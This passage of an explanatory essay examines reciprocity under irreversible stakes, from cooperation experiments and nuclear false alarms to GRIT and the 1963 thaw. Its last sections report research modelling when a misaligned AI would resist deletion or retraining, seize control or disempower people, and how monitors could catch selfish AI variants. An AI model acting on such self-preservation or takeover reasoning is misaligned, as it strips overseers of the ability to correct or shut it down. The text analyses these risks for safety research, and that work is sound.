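People were much slower to retaliate when a defection might have been a mistake. In the versions of the experiment that could support cooperation, the most common cooperative strategies waited for two or three bad rounds in a row before punishing, and cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. Many participants said afterwards that they had given their partners the benefit of the doubt. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016.

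A partner can exploit *tit-for-two-tats*, the strategy of retaliating only after two defections in a row, by alternating between defection and cooperation. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that the strategy was not an equilibrium in any version of their game, though it was popular in some. It did well because few people tried to exploit it.

### An answer that cannot be taken back

In the experiment, a player who wrongly punished a partner lost some points and could make peace in the next round. Suppose instead that each act of retaliation has a probability r, the escalation risk, of ruining both sides. The table shows how likely a single mistake is to end in ruin when both players use the same strategy. For tit-for-tat, each move has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, and the table gives the chance of ruin before another mistake interrupts the retaliation.

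| | r = 1% | r = 10% | r = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 34% | 85% | 100% |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 2% | 17% | 67% |
| Contrite tit-for-tat, if the player who erred knows it | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At r = 100 percent, contrition is useless because, although the player who made the mistake is ready to accept punishment and resume cooperation, the punishment leaves nobody to cooperate with. Generosity helps only when the player doesn't retaliate at all, which happens in a third of cases. At r = 1 percent, forgiveness helps more than in the ordinary game because it cuts short a run of retaliation that could kill.

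Tit-for-two-tats avoids ruin in every column because the player waits for a second observation before acting. That works only if the player would survive a real first attack. When the first attack can be decisive, the player has to get the second observation before the attack hits.

Even when forgiveness is possible, players have less room for it as time runs out. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (Hao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) studies players who can revise their actions until a deadline, and only their final actions count. In the paper's forgiving strategies, both players punish a deviation for a fixed share of the remaining time and then cooperate again. If the share is one-fifth, a punishment lasts 20 days when 100 days remain and one day when five remain. The planned level of cooperation also declines as the deadline approaches.

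### What an alarm proves

Suppose the chance of an attack on any one occasion is 1 in 1,000. A sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of the occasions when there is none. Only about 9 percent of its alarms are then real, because occasions without an attack are so much more common.

In 100,000 occasions there are, on average, 100 attacks, and the sensor detects 99 of them. There are also 99,900 occasions without an attack, and 1 percent of these produce 999 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

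99/(99 + 999) ≈ 9 percent.

The false alarms outnumber the real ones because peace is so much more common than attack. The result depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed beforehand:

| Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance of attack after the alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |

The same signal can therefore be almost no evidence of an attack in calm times but convincing evidence in a crisis. If a government responds to a false alarm by putting its forces on alert, the other side's sensors may detect the change.

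A second, equally accurate sensor makes a large difference if its errors are independent of the first's. If the first alarm means a 9 percent chance of attack, a second alarm raises the chance to 91 percent, and silence from the second sensor lowers it to 0.1 percent. A side that struck on every first alarm would make 999 mistaken strikes in 100,000 occasions. If it waited for a second alarm, it would make about 10 and fail to respond to one more real attack.

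Two sensors are not independent if they share a computer or if the same weather can cause false readings in both. A rival might also try to disable the second sensor before attacking.

### The value of waiting

Economists developed a general theory of this problem for decisions about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if left alone. People who preserve a valley this year can still dam it next year, but they can't easily undo a dam.

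Suppose a dam has a 60 percent chance of bringing a net gain of 10 and a 40 percent chance of bringing a net loss of 12. Building now is worth 6 − 4.8 = 1.2 on average, so a planner who must decide now should build. If the planner can learn the outcome by waiting a year, they will build only in the good case, which is worth 6 on average. Waiting is better as long as the delay reduces that value by less than 4.8.

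Economists call the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision *quasi-option value*. According to the OECD, it depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. The decision-maker does not have to be risk-averse. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher also assume that the information arrives with time, whatever the planner decides.

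A missile alarm meets these conditions, because within minutes other sensors will either detect warheads or not. But unlike the valley, which is still there after a year of waiting, a side under attack may be destroyed while it waits. The argument for delay holds only if the side can still respond after waiting.

To see how much of that ability a side needs, suppose it loses 70 points for a mistaken strike and gains 1,000 for responding to a real attack. It can strike on the first alarm, or wait for a second, independent sensor and strike only if that sensor confirms the attack. The table gives the average value of each choice compared with ignoring the alarm.

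| | Alarm has a 9% chance of being real | Alarm has a 50% chance of being real |
|---|---|---|
| Strike at once | 26 | 465 |
| Wait, certain to be able to respond later | 89 | 495 |
| Wait, 50% likely to be able to respond later | 44 | 247 |
| Wait, 20% likely to be able to respond later | 17 | 99 |

In calm times, waiting is better if the side has at least a 30 percent chance of being able to respond after an attack. When the alarm has an even chance of being real, the required chance rises to 94 percent. Forces that can survive a first strike therefore also protect against mistakes, and they matter most in a crisis.

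The assumption that responding in time is worth 1,000 points favours striking. If retaliation would save nobody, responding in time may be worth little or nothing. In that case, the side has no reason to strike on an alarm, however little time it has to decide, unless it has committed itself to retaliate.

### Three false alarms

On the morning of November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile launch. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the US bomber and missile forces. Fighter aircraft took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found that they had detected nothing, and called off the alarm within minutes.

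The US General Accounting Office, in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), traced the alarm to test data that had entered the live system. Early reports blamed an operator who loaded a training tape by mistake, while later ones describe a software test whose data reached the displays in a way that engineers could not reproduce. Several command centres saw the apparent attack, but they did not have independent evidence of it because the false data came from one place.

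A well-known story about this alarm may describe a different one. In his memoir *From the Shadows* (1996), former CIA director Robert Gates wrote that a caller woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning and told him that 2,200 missiles were incoming. Brzezinski was about to call President Carter when he learned in another call that the other warning systems showed nothing. The 1979 alarm came in daytime, so this more likely happened in the early hours of June 3, 1980, when a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm.

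On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. The usual explanation is that the satellites registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches. Relations were very tense at the time, as Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

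Petrov later explained that he distrusted the new system and thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The second reason is sound if the attacker needs a decisive blow, because five missiles could not have destroyed the Soviet ability to retaliate. But he was not certain, and in later interviews he put the odds that the attack was real at about even.

The story became public only in the 1990s, and most of what is known about Petrov's reasoning comes from Petrov himself. His job was to assess the warning and pass it on, though popular versions sometimes say he refused to launch missiles. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations stated that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States could have decided to use nuclear weapons based on a single warning system. If that was the practice in 1983, a wrong report from Petrov would still have needed confirmation from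 ground radars before any launch. It is unknown what Soviet leaders would have done in the few minutes before those radars could confirm or refute the report.

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar operators like a missile from a US submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews. The alert went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The rocket came down far from Russian territory.

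A single missile was less reassuring here than five had been in 1983, because analysts on both sides had considered that an attack might begin with one high-altitude explosion to blind the radars. Peter Pry, a former CIA analyst, called the incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear age. Others doubt that Russian leaders seriously considered launching, and suspect that Yeltsin, who was then fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya, played it up. Relations with the United States were far better than in 1983, so Russian leaders had much less reason to believe the alarm.

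## How can reciprocity be made to work again?

Better relations between Russia and the United States made the 1995 alarm easier to doubt, but both countries still had the weapons that made it dangerous. For reciprocity to work between such rivals, the victim must survive and be able to punish the attacker, and recovery must be possible afterwards. A secure second-strike force restores the victim's power to punish, but only by threatening ruin. Less drastic remedies limit what an attacker can gain from a single wrong, make penalties safer to use, or let a third party impose them.

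### Many small stakes instead of one

Suppose two militias agree to hand in 100 rifles each. If they do this in a single exchange, a militia that cheats has 100 rifles against an unarmed rival and can destroy it. If they hand in ten at a time, a militia that cheats in the first exchange has 100 rifles against 90. Because the stake was split, the rival survives and can punish the cheat by calling off the deal and keeping its remaining rifles.

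In Schelling's example, two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. If one pays first, the other is tempted not to pay. If they pay in small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment.

Equal steps don't carry equal risks, though. In the militias' tenth exchange, a militia that cheated would have ten rifles and the other would have none. If each militia instead hands in a tenth of the rifles it has left, cheating never puts one more than about 11 percent ahead. But each side still has 12 rifles after 20 exchanges and never quite reaches zero. Some stakes, such as an island that commands a harbour, are also hard to divide.

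The last instalment is a further problem, because after it there is nothing left to withhold. A self-interested player would not give it, and by backward induction nobody would give the earlier ones either. In 2000, the economists Marx and Matthews worked out one solution, which is to make the last instalment worth giving for its own sake.

In *Giving Little by Little*, Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund (2007) tested both ideas on 240 people in groups of three. Each person had six chips and earned 10 cents for each one they kept. Each chip given to the group earned every member 5 cents. In some versions, each member also got a 10-cent bonus if the group collected 12 chips.

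In a single round, the bonus justifies giving at most two chips, so three self-interested players can't reach the target of 12, and they give nothing. With four rounds, each player can give one chip per round and threaten to stop if the others do. In the last round, the chip that completes the target costs its owner 10 cents and earns them 15, so they have a reason to give it even without a threat. The table shows how many chips the groups gave on average.

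| | One round | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the bonus | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| Without the bonus | 2.7 | 5.2 |

With the bonus, 38 of 300 groups reached the target in four-round games, and none did in one-round games. But the extra rounds also nearly doubled giving without the bonus, even though self-interested players should then give nothing, however many rounds there are.

Schelling thought small steps help because they let people test each other's good faith. People did give more often when the others had just given. But Duffy and colleagues also ran a four-round version in which nobody learned what the others had given, and contributions were about as high. Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001) had suggested in *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game* that small commitments help by keeping generous players from giving far more than the rest, but that explanation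 also requires people to see what others give. Splitting a stake seems to help for a reason neither theory explains. The benefit also faded with practice. With four rounds and the bonus, giving fell from 8.4 chips in the first five games to 5.0 in the last five.

### Concessions that cannot be taken back

The other way to deal with the last instalment is to never reach it. In *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, Lockwood and Thomas (2002) studied two players who can raise their level of cooperation in each round but never lower it. One of their examples is disarmament, since complex weapons may be hard to rebuild. In their model, the irreversible move is a concession rather than an attack, and neither player can eliminate the other.

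Irreversibility helps because nobody can take back what they have given. It also means that a player can't punish a partner by reducing its own cooperation and can only refuse to increase it.

In one of their examples, a player at level c loses c²/2 points a round and receives points equal to its partner's level. The two do best together when both are at level 1, where each gains half a point a round. But if one player went straight to 1, it would have nothing left to withhold, and a partner who stayed at 0 would receive a point a round for ever.

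With δ = 0.8, the best path on which both players move together starts at 0.4. It then rises to 0.5, 0.56 and 0.59, reaches about 0.69 in the tenth round and approaches 0.8 without reaching it. If there were a last step, neither player would take it, because no later step would follow as a reward.

The limit is 0.8 because the reward for each step comes a round later. At level c, each extra unit of cooperation lowers a player's payoff by about c points in every round from now on. The reward is the partner's next increase, which is worth 1 point per unit but only δ after discounting for the delay. Steps of equal size are therefore worth taking only while c is below δ. Above δ, a step is worth taking only if the next one is larger. Such growing steps would soon take both players past 1, where more cooperation makes them worse off, so neither could believe that the other would continue.

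More patient players get closer to full cooperation, with a limit of 0.95 at δ = 0.95, but no δ below 1 allows them to reach it. The loss is modest in this example, because the best path gives the players a fraction δ of the value of full cooperation, or 80 percent at δ = 0.8.

How far players can cooperate depends on how the giver's loss changes with the amount given. Suppose each unit takes half a point from the giver and brings the receiver 1 point, up to some maximum. Players with δ above 0.5 can then get as close to the maximum as they like, and at δ = 0.8 each step toward it is 62.5 percent of the one before. If δ is 0.5 or lower, they can't cooperate at all.

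Lockwood and Thomas also found that it helps if players can take back a small part of what they have given. This makes cheating more profitable, but it increases the punishment for cheating even more. If players are patient enough and can take back any fixed share, however small, they can cooperate fully right away. A disarmament treaty might therefore be more stable if the parties first stored their weapons and destroyed them later, as long as neither could get its weapons out fast enough to win.

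### Penalties mild enough to use

A victim also needs a penalty that it is willing to use. Suppose a relationship is worth 100 points to each side, and both lose all 100 if a penalty escalates into mutual ruin. A wrongdoer gains some number of points from a wrong. If the victim doesn't impose a penalty, the wrongdoer repeats the wrong once, and the victim loses that same number of points. The victim will impose a penalty if preventing the repeat saves it more points than it would lose on average from the risk of ruin. The wrongdoer will hold back if it expects to lose more points from the penalty than it would gain from the wrong.

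| Penalty | Total cost to the wrongdoer | Escalation risk | Average cost of the risk to the victim | Wrongs it deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 4 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.1 to 4 points |
| Moderate | 12 | 2% | 2 | 2 to 12 points |
| Severe | 50 | 10% | 10 | 10 to 50 points |

Suppose the wrongdoer has 100 opportunities, 90 worth 3 points each and 10 worth 20. A victim with only the severe penalty deters just the 10 large wrongs, because everyone knows the victim won't run a 10-point risk to save 3 points. The mild penalty alone would deter the 90 small wrongs and prevent more harm, 270 points against 200, although this would reverse if the large wrongs were worth 40 points each. A victim with all three penalties can deter wrongs worth anywhere from 0.1 to 50 points, which leaves much less room for salami tactics.

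Schelling made a similar point about foreign aid. Ending all aid would hurt both sides so much that the recipient may not believe the threat. A threat to make a small cut for each small misuse of funds is easier to believe, and if the recipient doubts it at first, the donor can carry it out with little harm to either side.

Suspending a benefit can also be reversed. If the accusation turns out to be false, the donor can restart the payments and pay the arrears, so a mistake does little more than delay the money. This is valuable when most accusations are false.

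Compensation can make punishment unnecessary. Suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma defects by accident and gets 5 points while its partner gets 0. If it hands over 3 points, the partner has what it would have earned from cooperation, so it has no reason to retaliate. The player who defected is left with 2, so it wouldn't have gained by defecting on purpose. Both sides can go on cooperating without risk of escalation, as long as they agree on what happened.

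### When the victim is gone

Unlike the measures above, a deposit held by an outsider can work even when the victim is eliminated, because the outsider can punish the attacker by keeping the deposit. In the earlier model, a player with δ = 0.9 who is certain to eliminate its partner and would get M = 4 afterwards can expect 41 points from attacking and 30 from cooperating. If the player has first deposited something worth more than 11 points, which it would lose by attacking, cooperating becomes the better choice.

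Patient players have to leave a larger deposit, because an attacker would enjoy its winnings for so long. At δ = 0.99, the deposit must be worth more than 101 points, or about 34 rounds of income from cooperation. The outsider must also hold the deposit for as long as an attack is possible, and be able to refuse if the survivor demands it back.

An outsider can also deter an attack by punishing the attacker directly. If the punishment would leave a successful attacker with nothing, and the attacker has δ = 0.9, a 31 percent chance that the outsider will act is enough. New entrants play a similar role in Wiseman's model of cartels.

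Inspectors protect the victim earlier, by giving it time to respond before it is too weak. Suppose they have a 20 percent chance each month of discovering a secret weapons programme. If the weapon takes a year to build, they have a 93 percent chance of discovering it in time. If it takes three months, the chance is 49 percent. Disarmament makes their task harder, because a cheat needs fewer hidden weapons, and less time, to gain a decisive lead. Openness can even help an attacker, as it did in the rocket experiment.

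### Who punishes the strongest?

Outside enforcement works badly against a party stronger than the enforcer. The World Trade Organization judges disputes but leaves the penalty to the wronged country, which may suspend trade concessions in proportion to the harm until the other side complies. A small country's suspension may hardly affect a large one. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto enforcement, so the Council can't order action against any of them. A world enforcer without a rival would solve this problem, but nobody could stop it from eliminating parties for its own gain.

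Weaker parties can join forces instead. Suppose the strongest state has a strength of 5 and two others have 3 each. Together, the two weaker states have 6 and can resist it. But if the strongest state eliminates one of them and takes its resources, it has 8 against 3 and nobody can punish it. The weaker states therefore have to resist the first attack together, and each will do so only if it expects the other to join, as in the stag hunt.

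A strong party may also want limits on itself. Fearon's rising state, for example, would have avoided a war if it could have bound itself to a permanent agreement. Schelling observed that a company benefits from being open to lawsuits because nobody would lend to it otherwise. Courts let companies make binding promises, and some people propose extending this to contracts with AI systems. States have no comparable court, so a rising state would have to accept limits it could not remove once it was strong.

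### An arms race in reverse

Deposits, inspections and treaties all require an agreement, and hostile parties may be too suspicious to negotiate one. According to *Unilateral Initiatives*, people who wanted one Cold War side to move first often believed that fear and old antagonisms made joint disarmament impossible. They accepted that moving first was risky but thought that continuing to arm was riskier.

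The psychologist Charles Osgood turned this idea into a detailed strategy called *graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction*, or GRIT. He told a meeting at Harvard that the arms race itself offered some hope, because the great powers were used to responding to each other's moves (*Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'*, The Harvard Crimson, 1961).

One side begins by announcing a small concession in advance, describing it as part of a deliberate policy and inviting the other side to respond in some way. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) lists Osgood's other rules. The initiatives should be sincere and cover different fields and places, and each announcement should come as a surprise. They should continue for a long time even if the other side does nothing at first, but the initiator should take larger risks only as the other side reciprocates. An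 article from Harvard's Belfer Center adds that the United States could reverse such steps without major harm to its security if they failed.

GRIT is mainly a way to recover from mutual retaliation. When two tit-for-tat players are stuck retaliating, one of them has to cooperate without waiting for the other, and GRIT lets it do this while limiting its losses. If each concession loses the initiator 1 point and the rival ignores six of them, the initiator has lost 6 points. It has to be able to survive that loss, so GRIT does not protect a party that is already close to defeat.

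Osgood's steps grow, while those on Lockwood and Thomas's best path shrink. Lockwood and Thomas's players know each other's aims and need only a reason to continue, and the promise of all the later steps makes a large first one safe. Osgood's two sides don't know what the other wants, so a small first step lets them find out at little risk. Duffy and colleagues cite an experiment that supports starting small. James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson split a single prisoner's dilemma into two plays, and people cooperated more, especially when the first play had the lower stakes.

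When each step is larger than the last, a rival that plans to cheat on the largest one has reason to reciprocate the small ones, just as a double agent has reason to send accurate reports. Shrinking steps avoid this problem. The initiator should therefore never take a step so large that the rival could win outright by not reciprocating, however well the earlier ones went.

### The thaw of 1963

The best-known case began on June 10, 1963, when President Kennedy announced in his speech *Towards a Strategy of Peace* that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni studied what followed in his article *The Kennedy Experiment*. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered an end to the production of strategic bombers five days later. Within ten days of the speech the two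 governments had agreed on a "hotline", and a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere followed. The Belfer Center also lists reciprocal cuts in defence budgets, troops in Central Europe and the production of nuclear material for weapons, and concludes that the strategy worked.

By autumn the exchange was slowing down. Etzioni thought that the initiatives had succeeded too well and that the administration feared public hopes were running too high. West Germany and other allies objected, and an election year was coming. The Soviet Union had also begun to offer its own initiatives, so the United States had to respond or spoil the new mood, and it risked losing control of the process. The Belfer Center article argues that Etzioni missed further steps under President Johnson, so the exchange may have lasted longer than he thought.

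It is less clear that Kennedy's first move caused the Soviet concessions. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, credits the speech with impressing Khrushchev and producing the treaty. But the speech was partly a reply. According to American University, Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who carried messages between the two leaders, met Khrushchev in April and told Kennedy that his tepid response so far had frustrated Khrushchev. Kennedy asked how he could show his sincerity, and Cousins suggested the speech. The hotline agreement probably also rested on earlier work, since ten days is very little time to negotiate one from scratch.

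The Cuban missile crisis of the previous October may have made both leaders more willing to compromise, in which case they might have made many of the same concessions whoever went first. *Back from the Brink*, Weil's student thesis on Khrushchev's foreign policy, concludes that leaders are most likely to change their beliefs after an event like the crisis. Weil also considers rival explanations for Soviet behaviour, including the nuclear balance, the split with China and politics at home.

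Kennedy was not following Osgood's plan either. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later said that he had not heard of GRIT until recently, and that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. Each side's concessions may still have prompted the other's, but nobody tested the full strategy, with its planned series of growing risks. Clinton St. Quarterly also notes that neither side gave up anything that would limit its later choices, and the treaty still allowed underground tests. Neither government ever had to trust the other with a concession that could have left it unable to retaliate.

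## Can people and AI systems rely on reciprocity with one another?

Throughout the thaw of 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union could each still retaliate. People and an advanced AI system might not both keep that ability for long. A company can delete an AI system, and a capable enough system might permanently disempower people. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this gives both sides a reason to attack first, and that a change in the law could give them a reason to trade instead.

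### Why each side might attack first

Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, consider AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can and carry out long plans on its own. They assume that it is partly *misaligned*, meaning that some of its goals differ from those its developers wanted, and that it might win a fight with people but could not be sure of it.

Under present law, an AI system is its developer's property. If the system's goals overlap with the developer's by 40 percent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 percent, the developer has good reason to delete or retrain it. Either would prevent the system from achieving its goals, so it has reason to resist. Since governments would probably help the developer, the system may treat everyone as a threat. Each side would try to make its attack final, because an opponent that was only weakened could strike back.

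Salib and Goldstein use these payoffs, which are illustrative:

| | The AI holds back | The AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People hold back | 3,000 each | People 0, AI 5,000 |
| People attack | People 5,000, AI 0 | 1,000 each |

An irreversible conflict between people and an AI system is a prisoner's dilemma with a single round. Legal penalties would not deter the AI, because it already expects people to shut it down and has nothing further to lose.

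A right not to be deleted would help only in some cases. Owners could still make an AI work almost entirely for them, and it would obey if that left it with more than the 1,000 points it could expect from a fight. Suppose the right gives an obedient AI 1,500 points and leaves people 3,500. The AI then prefers to obey, and people prefer this to the 3,000 points they get from leaving it alone. But if an unopposed attack is worth 3,999 points instead of 5,000, people have only 3,999 to share, so they can't give the AI more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000. People would also gain by taking the right away later, so the AI might not trust it to last.

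### Many small trades

The two sides could sign a contract not to attack each other, but after a successful attack nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit, and there might be no court to hear it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AI systems make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages. For example, an AI could design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and courts can enforce deals of that size. If each deal earns both sides 3 points, after 1,667 deals each will have earned more than the 5,000 points it could have won by attacking.

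Splitting disarmament into small steps keeps either side from gaining a decisive lead. Small trades don't prevent such a lead, and they work only by giving an attacker something to lose.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just increase the number of deals needed. But with a discount factor of δ, an endless series of deals is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of deals is enough. Both sides would have to value next year at least 80 percent as much as this year if they made one deal a day, or about 97 percent as much if they made one a week.

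A bigger problem is that the winner of a fight gets its 5,000 points only once, although a survivor that controlled all the world's computers could keep using them every year. As in the earlier model of elimination, trade can prevent a fight only if the survivor would earn less alone than by trading.

Even when trade is worth more than attacking, fear can still cause a war. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their remedy, granting AI systems rights, turns the dilemma into a stag hunt. If trade is worth 5,100 points to each side, holding back is best only when the chance that the other side attacks is at most 9 percent. If trade is worth 10,000, the limit is 83 percent. They recommend granting the rights early, while people could still take what the AI produces, because giving up that advantage would show that people mean to cooperate.

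They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these cases could replace the other's workers with copies of its own workers.

### When the AI needs nobody

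An AI that is better than people at every task might still hire them. Salib and Goldstein compare it to a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost work. An AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use the chips for something more valuable. But if it is short of energy, which people need too, it may do better to take the energy and let them starve.

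Salib and Goldstein accept that trade offers no protection against an AI that could win a conflict with almost no losses and has no use for human work. To delay the arrival of such an AI, they would forbid AI systems to buy weapons or improve themselves without human oversight. They also suggest a device that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt an AI more than it would hurt people. The device could go off by mistake, as any automatic retaliation could.

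*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) calculates how much an AI that cares nothing for people must depend on them for cooperation to leave them no worse off than before AI. Suppose people need 20 percent of all resources for that. If the AI could produce 70 percent as much without people as with them, they contribute 30 percent of its output, so it would give up at most 30 percent of the resources to keep their cooperation. If it could produce 90 percent as much alone, it would give up at most 10 percent, which is less than people need.

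People can also protect themselves by being able to do damage. Let θ be the share of its full output that the AI could produce alone, γ the share that people could destroy if bargaining failed, and x the share of resources that people need. An AI without any concern for people will leave them that much only if

x < (1 − θ) + γ.

With θ = 0.9 and γ = 0.15, the right side is 25 percent, so the AI could accept people's 20 percent. But if the AI's output then grew tenfold and people could still do only the same damage, γ would fall to 0.015 and the AI would give up at most 11.5 percent.

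The two sides can also be at peace without people being well off. A deal only has to leave people better off than they would be if bargaining broke down, so a powerful AI could make them worse off than before it existed without ever attacking. Mohseni adds that laws protecting people after they have lost their leverage would need an enforcer. If the enforcer is another AI, its values matter as much as those of the first.

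An AI that needs nothing from people might leave them alone, but only if it also did not want their land, energy or materials. Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing if they were left alone. The argument also assumes, without proof, that AI systems will become less dependent on people as they become more capable.

### A pause instead of deletion

An AI's incentive to escape human control depends partly on what being switched off means. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) considers an AI that earns the same reward every round until people shut it down permanently. If the reward is 1 point, the chance of shutdown is 1 percent a round and the discount factor δ is 0.99, staying under control is worth about 50 points. Seizing control is worth 99 points minus any points lost in the takeover, so the AI prefers to seize control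 if it would lose fewer than about 49. At δ = 0.9, it would stay under control even if it lost no points in a takeover, because seizing control would be worth 9 points and staying about 9.2.

A patient AI is therefore more dangerous here than an impatient one, as in the wars for a permanent prize. The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt led to shutdown, an AI with δ = 0.99 would need at least a 51 percent chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile, even if trying had no other downside.

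Making shutdown reversible removes most of the AI's reason to resist it. Suppose that people switch the AI off for ten rounds and then let it continue. At δ = 0.99, staying under control is then worth about 91 points, and a takeover is worthwhile only if it uses up less than about 8 points.

In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) draw a similar distinction on legal grounds. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, among others, worry that giving AI systems rights would make dangerous ones harder to switch off. Alexander and Simon reply that even if a future AI had a right to continued existence, US law would let the authorities suspend it, as long as they saved its state and reviewed the case. They compare this to quarantine and pre-trial detention. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

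A pause reduces an AI's incentive to resist only if the AI believes that people will switch it back on. An AI that people have judged dangerous has good reason to doubt that.

### Why capable AI agents might fight each other

AI agents that work for different people can come into conflict too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways groups of agents can go wrong. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may fight, and agents that should be competing may collude. Making each agent loyal to its owner would not prevent conflict, because the owners may want incompatible things. Hammond and colleagues also warn that developers test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will increasingly interact with one another.

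Greater intelligence may not prevent destructive fights, even though they usually leave everyone worse off than some available deal. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that bargaining well is a separate skill, and points out that human intelligence has not prevented wars. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, a post for the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton builds on Fearon's work to explain why even perfectly rational agents might fight.

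Private information is one reason conflicts start. If an agent hides how strong it is or how willing it is to fight, a rival may gamble that the agent will give in. Revealing the truth could prevent the fight but might also expose a weakness. AI agents may have a way around this that governments lack. They could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report back only what the agents need to reach a deal.

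Another reason is that agents may be unable to commit to peace, as with Fearon's rising state. Here too AI agents might have an advantage, because they could jointly build a successor designed to carry out their treaty.

Clifton doubts these solutions will arrive in time. AI systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect one another or design trustworthy successors. An agent that stops to make itself more transparent may also fall behind its rivals. A partial improvement could make things worse, because an agent whose threats are easier to believe has more reason to make them.

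Agents that are very good at making commitments can still make incompatible ones. Suppose two agents have to divide 100 points. Each commits to demanding either 40 or 60 before it knows what the other has done, and if both demand 60, they fight and get nothing. An agent that demands 40 is sure to get 40. Demanding 60 yields more on average if the chance that the other agent demands 40 is above two-thirds. If each agent puts that chance at 70 percent, both demand 60 and they fight.

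If a fight cost each agent 100 points, an agent would demand 60 only when the chance that the other would give in was above 87.5 percent. This risk makes both agents more careful, but they can still misjudge each other. In an ordinary repeated game they could learn from the first clash and lower their demands, but agents that have destroyed each other cannot. Clifton suggests that agents could commit in advance to a second way of bargaining in case their first commitments clash.

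### Should an AI agent let others exploit it?

An agent that always demands 40 never ends up in a fight. It gets 10 points less than it would from an equal split, but that loss is small compared with ruin. Developers could therefore try to reduce the risk of catastrophe by building powerful agents that tolerate some exploitation.

But a rival that knows how much an agent will tolerate can exploit the agent up to that limit, and the limit may be easier to discover for an AI than for a government. If a developer runs thousands of copies of the same agent, a rival can test one copy and learn how the rest will behave.

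Competition may also eliminate agents that give way. In one of Mohseni's models, AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose cooperative variants leave 10 percent of their resources to people, while selfish ones leave nothing. If monitors catch half of the selfish variants and take 30 percent of the resources of each one caught, selfish variants lose 15 percent on average. That is more than cooperative variants give up, so the selfish ones die out. If the monitors come from the same AI population, monitoring works only while less than a third of the population is selfish. An agent that gives way to its rivals would be at a similar disadvantage, and its losses would also make the rivals stronger.

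Clifton mentions a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for bargaining between agents that disagree about what is fair. An agent accepts less than it considers fair, but only on terms that leave the other side no better off than a fair deal would. It can do this by randomly refusing some unfair demands. If the agent considers an equal split of 100 points fair and a rival demands 60, accepting 80 percent of the time gives the rival 48 points on average, less than the 50 it could have had by asking for an equal split.

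A 20 percent chance of a fight is hard to accept if the fight would be fatal. But the more harmful the fight, the less often the agent has to refuse. If each side would lose 100 points in a fight, refusing 7 percent of the time is enough to leave the rival with less than 50 points on average.

If the rival demands 60 anyway, an agent with this policy gets about 30 points on average, compared with 40 if it had given way. Refusing is worthwhile only if it discourages such demands, and it cannot discourage a rival that has already committed itself.

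### Making a clash less harmful

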